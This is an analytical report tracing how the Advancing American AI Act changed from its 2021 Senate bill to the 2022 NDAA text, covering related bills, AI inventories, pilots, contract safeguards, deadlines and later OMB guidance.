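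The bill's size made it harder to scrutinize. It ran to 4,408 pages and mentioned AI at least 135 times, according to Vincent (2022), in *The 2023 NDAA Reflects DOD's Maturation in Unleashing AI, Experts Say*. House members voted two days after its release. Vincent's article was about military AI, the natural focus for coverage of a defense bill. The Armed Services Committee's summary would not have helped members much with the outside measures, because it leaves out their details.

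Attaching the AI provisions to the NDAA also made the votes hard to interpret. A senator who opposed the AI inventories but supported the military pay raise had to accept or reject both. The 83-11 vote for the NDAA therefore shows little about how senators viewed the AI provisions.

S. 1353 might not have had a long debate on the Senate floor even as a standalone bill. The Senate passes most modest bills on government management by unanimous consent, often in a few minutes and without a recorded vote. S. 1353 had already been through a committee meeting with amendments and a recorded vote, which is more than some additions to defense bills receive.

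But that route lets any one senator stop a bill by objecting, and three members of the Homeland Security Committee had voted against this one. Their objections would have forced Schumer either to set aside several days of floor time or to bargain with them over the text. As part of the NDAA, the provisions could pass without the three senators' consent or a public answer to their objections.

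## How the enacted text differs from the bill and builds on the 2020 measures

Most of the large changes to S. 1353 came within a month of its introduction. Schumer's USICA substitute amendment of 18 May 2021 contains most of the wording that Congress enacted nineteen months later.

BillTrack50's machine-written summary of the reported bill matches Schumer's substitute on the main points it covers. The summary gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell from it whether the committee or Schumer's drafters made a particular change. The committee more likely did, since it supplied that division of the package.

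| Subject | As introduced, April 2021 | As reported (summary) | Schumer's substitute, May 2021 | As enacted, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot projects | At least five | A pilot program | Four | Four |
| Contract safeguards | Procurement office and council of purchasing officials, for ten years | OMB | OMB, for five years | OMB, for five years |
| Inventories | Every year for ten years | Required | Kept continuously for five years | Kept continuously for five years |
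| Exemptions | None for the Defense Department | None mentioned | None | Defense Department from inventories; intelligence agencies from the whole Act |
| Purchasing powers | Two expanded | Expanded | Two expanded | Two expanded |

### Changes made by May 2021

The May text reduced what the bill required of agencies. Schumer's substitute and the Act both omit the duty to check existing AI against OMB's guidance and to fix or retire whatever conflicted with it. An agency can therefore list a questionable system in its inventory without violating section 7225, although OMB can require a check through its own guidance.

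At the same time, OMB no longer had to update its guidance every year or brief Congress annually on keeping it current. The bill would have required OMB to set up an online directory of inventories, which the Act only encourages. The May text also dropped the section authorizing funding and the arrangement to pay for pilots from the Technology Modernization Fund.

Schumer's substitute expanded the contract provisions in one respect, adding protection of the AI itself, including training data and algorithms, against misuse, tampering and sabotage. It also required agencies running pilots to evaluate the risks and write a plan for reducing them.

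### Changes made after May 2021

The exemption for intelligence agencies was added between June 2021 and October 2022. When the Senate passed USICA in June 2021, the package's AI provisions ended at section 4207, on purchasing powers. The contents list of Peters and Portman's amendment of 11 October 2022 includes an eighth section, on the intelligence community. As enacted, section 7228 exempts every "element" of the intelligence community from the whole Act, including the CIA and intelligence offices inside civilian departments, such as the one at Homeland Security.

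The Defense Department's exemption is narrower and harder to date. Section 7225(d) of the Act, a single sentence, exempts the department from the inventory section, but the rest of the Act still treats it as an agency. Schumer's substitute lacks the exemption. The October 2022 contents list shows only section headings, so it can't establish whether the exemption had been added by then.

The enacted text in AGORA's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) also differs from the May 2021 version in whom OMB must hear from when it writes its guidance. Congress removed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which both 2021 texts named, from the list and added the head of GSA, the Chief Financial Officers Council, academia and industry experts. OMB may still consult the board, and it must still consider the views of other privacy and civil rights experts.

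The Act added fraud, waste and improper payments to the pilot program's list of possible subjects. It also directed OMB to work with the Treasury's payments bureau, the council of federal inspectors general and the committee overseeing pandemic relief spending.

The enacted text strengthens privacy protection in the pilots. Schumer's substitute, like the introduced bill, would have had OMB favor projects that would benefit from techniques such as differential privacy. Section 7226(b)(5) makes OMB require agencies to use such techniques "when feasible" to reduce risks to privacy or national security. The exception is wide because the Act has no test of feasibility, but an agency now needs a reason for leaving the techniques out.

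### The GOOD AI Act

The heading of section 7224(d), "artificial intelligence hygiene", was in S. 1353 in April 2021, and nearly all of the enacted subsection was in Schumer's substitute in May. The subsection therefore did not originate in another bill by Peters and Portman, the Government Ownership and Oversight of Data in Artificial Intelligence Act, or GOOD AI Act (S. 3035), which Peters introduced on 21 October 2021. Both deal with AI contracts, use the same heading and share long passages.

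The separate bill almost certainly borrowed its contract provisions from USICA. USICA had stalled in the House by that autumn, and the separate bill gave the provisions another chance to become law. Peters and Portman may have intended this, although their public statement describes the bill as part of their wider work on safe and ethical AI.

The committee approved the GOOD AI Act, with a substitute amendment, by a voice vote on a group of bills on 3 November 2021. Johnson and Hawley, who had opposed S. 1353 in May, were present, but a voice vote leaves no record of how each senator voted. Peters reported the bill on 28 February 2022, and Congress Docket's *GOOD AI Act of 2021* (2021) lists no later action. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 over five years.

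The two texts in the U.S. Senate's *GOOD AI Act of 2021* (2022) are stricter than section 7224(d) in several places:

- OMB would have had 45 days to create a formal "Artificial Intelligence Hygiene Working Group". The Act has an unnamed working group and no date for forming it.
- OMB would have had to "implement" a way of safeguarding contracts within a year. The Act requires it to "develop an initial means" of doing so.
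- Contracts would have had to cover "requirements" for securing AI systems. Under the Act they need only include "considerations".
- The provisions would have lasted ten years, against five in the Act.

On each point the Act follows the May 2021 wording. The committee also added a paragraph to the GOOD AI Act letting OMB vary contract requirements by risk, but Congress left it out of the Advancing American AI Act. The only change to the subsection after May 2021 added the secretary of energy to the officials OMB must consult on security. The GOOD AI Act has no such list, so that change cannot have come from it either.

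The bill is more useful as evidence of why senators wanted the safeguards. In *GOOD AI Act of 2021* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs warned that some contractors were reportedly copying data they handled for agencies into their own databases. It added that AI contracts, unlike those for cybersecurity support, generally lacked clauses written for the technology. Senators could have read this report ten months before they voted on the NDAA, but not the committee's report on S. 1353.

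In a press release on the GOOD AI Act, a different bill, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee described contracts that would make the government the "ultimate owner" of collected information. Section 7224(d) of the enacted text goes less far, requiring contracts to "address" ownership without specifying who the owner should be.

### Purchasing powers and S. 4552

The only related bill that LegiScan lists for S. 1353 is S. 4552, the Extension of Authority to Acquire Innovative Commercial Items Act of 2022. Peters and Portman also sponsored that bill, which would have made the same changes as section 7227(a) to the simplified competition for innovative products.

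The Senate passed S. 4552 by unanimous consent on 20 September 2022, ten days before the program was due to end. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked the chamber to take the bill out of committee and consider it at once, according to the Congressional Record's *Extension of Authority to Acquire Innovative Commercial Items Act of 2022* (2022). The next day the Senate sent it to the House, where it died, according to LegiScan's *Extension of Authority to Acquire Innovative Commercial Items Act of 2022* (2022).

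S. 4552 seems to have contributed nothing to the Act's wording. The best clue is a grammatical slip in Schumer's substitute, which changes the program's end date "by striking" one year "and insert" another. The text of S. 4552 from BillSponsor (2022) corrects this to "inserting", but the Act has "insert", so its drafters were evidently working from the older text.

A companion bill, S. 4553, covered the Department of Homeland Security's power to make research and prototype agreements. The bill closely matches section 7227(b). The committee reported it on 15 September 2022, and the Senate passed it five days later, also by unanimous consent, according to ProPublica (2022). The House did not pass this bill either.

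Section 7227(b) updates one cross-reference from the May 2021 text. That text cites section 2371b of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, on defense prototype projects, and the Act uses the section's new number, 4022. S. 4553 also uses the new number, but any drafter checking the reference in 2022 would have made the same correction.

Johnson, Paul and Hawley did not block unanimous consent for either of the two small bills, so purchasing powers were probably not their main objection to S. 1353. But senators sometimes let a bill pass that they would vote against.

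A smaller addition, section 7227(c), encourages GSA to try commercial software for spotting supply chain risks. Schumer's substitute already included this provision, and the Act added a duty to consult the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that deals with such risks.

### The duty to "consider"

Section 7224(a) is the Act's main link to the 2020 measures. It directs OMB to "consider" Executive Order 13960's principles, along with the commission's advice and outside views, when writing the guidance that section 104(a) of the AI in Government Act requires.

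Section 7224(a) requires OMB to consider the principles, so OMB must take them into account but may decide against them. Had Congress required OMB to comply, guidance that contradicted a principle would have broken the law. Under the enacted text, OMB could decide that the benefits of an opaque system outweighed the order's call for "understandable" AI, and write its guidance accordingly. The section also gives agencies no instructions. A principle reaches them through this route only if OMB puts it in the memorandum, because the AI in Government Act requires their plans to be consistent with that memorandum.

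Section 7224(d) of the Act uses a stronger verb for contracts, requiring OMB to find a way to ensure that they "align with" the guidance. The contract safeguards therefore depended on the overdue memorandum, for which the Act set no new deadline.

It is less clear whether OMB must consider the same material each time it revises the guidance. Section 7224(a) refers to developing the guidance under section 104(a), while section 104(d) governs updates. The GOOD AI Act, introduced a month after the original deadline, applied its version of the duty to updates under section 104(d), as if the first memorandum already existed. The Advancing American AI Act's wording better fit the facts in December 2022, when OMB had not yet issued that memorandum. OMB could argue that section 7224(a) applies only to the first memorandum, but an update is arguably still the guidance that section 104(a) requires.

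The Advancing American AI Act takes its definition of AI from the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, as the AI in Government Act and Executive Order 13960 had done. It does not use the newer definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

### The inventory in the order and in the Act

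Section 7225 made the AI inventory a statutory requirement. It directs OMB to require each agency head to prepare and maintain a list of current and planned uses of AI, whereas the 2020 executive order had placed the duty on agencies directly.

| | Executive Order 13960 | Section 7225 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | New inventory every year | Kept up continuously |
| Independent regulatory agencies | Excluded | Included |
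| Defense Department | Excluded | Excluded |
| Research and common commercial products | Excluded | No express exclusion |
| Publication | Within 120 days of completion | In a manner OMB chooses |
| Existing AI that breaks the rules | Plan to fix or retire it | No requirement |
| End date | None | After five years |

The Act's definition of an "artificial intelligence system" excludes commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. But section 7225 refers to "artificial intelligence use cases", which the Act does not define, so the exclusion does not clearly apply there. In practice, OMB's instructions to agencies determine whether it applies.

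Both measures allow agencies to withhold protected information from the public. The Act therefore made the existence of inventories more secure than their completeness.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

Every period in the Act starts on 23 December 2022.

| Date | What was due | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2023 (60 days) | OMB to require inventories | 7225(a) |
| 23 March 2023 (90 days) | First OMB briefing to Congress on contract safeguards | 7224(d) |
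| 21 June 2023 (180 days) | Homeland Security's AI policies, and its inspector general's review of training needs | 7224(b), (c) |
| 19 September 2023 (270 days) | OMB to choose four new uses of AI | 7226(a) |
| 23 December 2023 (1 year) | Contract safeguards ready and four pilots started | 7224(d), 7226(b) |
| 23 December 2024 (2 years) | First update of the contract safeguards | 7224(d) |
| 23 December 2025 (3 years) | Working AI capability in each pilot | 7226(b) |
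| 23 December 2027 (5 years) | Contract and pilot provisions expire | 7224(d), 7226(d) |

The inventory section has no sunset clause like those for contracts and pilots. OMB must impose the inventory duty within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". If the five years run from the 60-day deadline, the duty ends on 21 February 2028, about two months after the contract and pilot provisions expire. If they run from enactment, it ends on 23 December 2027. Either way, Executive Order 13960 would still require agencies to keep inventories afterwards unless a president had revoked it.

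Section 7227 extended the program for buying innovative products to 2027 and Homeland Security's power to make research and prototype agreements to 30 September 2024. The duty to consider the order's principles has no end date.

### OMB guidance and later bills

OMB issued the guidance, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, two and a half years after the AI in Government Act's deadline. The memorandum cited that statute, the Advancing American AI Act and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It required annual inventories. It also went well beyond general principles by making agencies test AI that affected people's rights or safety and assess its impact, or stop using it unless an exception applied. A second memorandum, M-24-18, covered contracts and followed in the autumn, about nine months after the date in section 7224(d).

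Both statutes remained in force after President Trump revoked the 2023 order. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced its two memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 again cited both statutes, this time alongside Trump's January 2025 order on AI. It merged the categories for rights and safety into a single "high-impact" category and kept the inventories. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, on buying large language models, under a separate Trump order against ideological bias in AI.

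The inventories have grown quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared 11 of them in July 2025. Reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, according to the passage quoted in Citizens Against Government Waste's *Artificial Intelligence the Smart Play Is Stay Out of the Way*. OMB counted more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies in December 2024. Some of the growth probably reflects fuller reporting, because OMB gave agencies much more detailed instructions that year.

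Peters tried to build on the Act in June 2024 by introducing the PREPARED for AI Act with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The Senate bill, titled *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment*, gives its aim as "safe, responsible, and agile" buying, development and use of AI by the government. It would have required agencies to assess the risks of an AI system before buying or using it, which the Advancing American AI Act requires only for the pilots. The Homeland Security Committee approved the bill that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. A House bill to consolidate the existing laws on agency AI, the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, also won committee approval in 2024 but went no further. Both bills expired with that Congress in January 2025.
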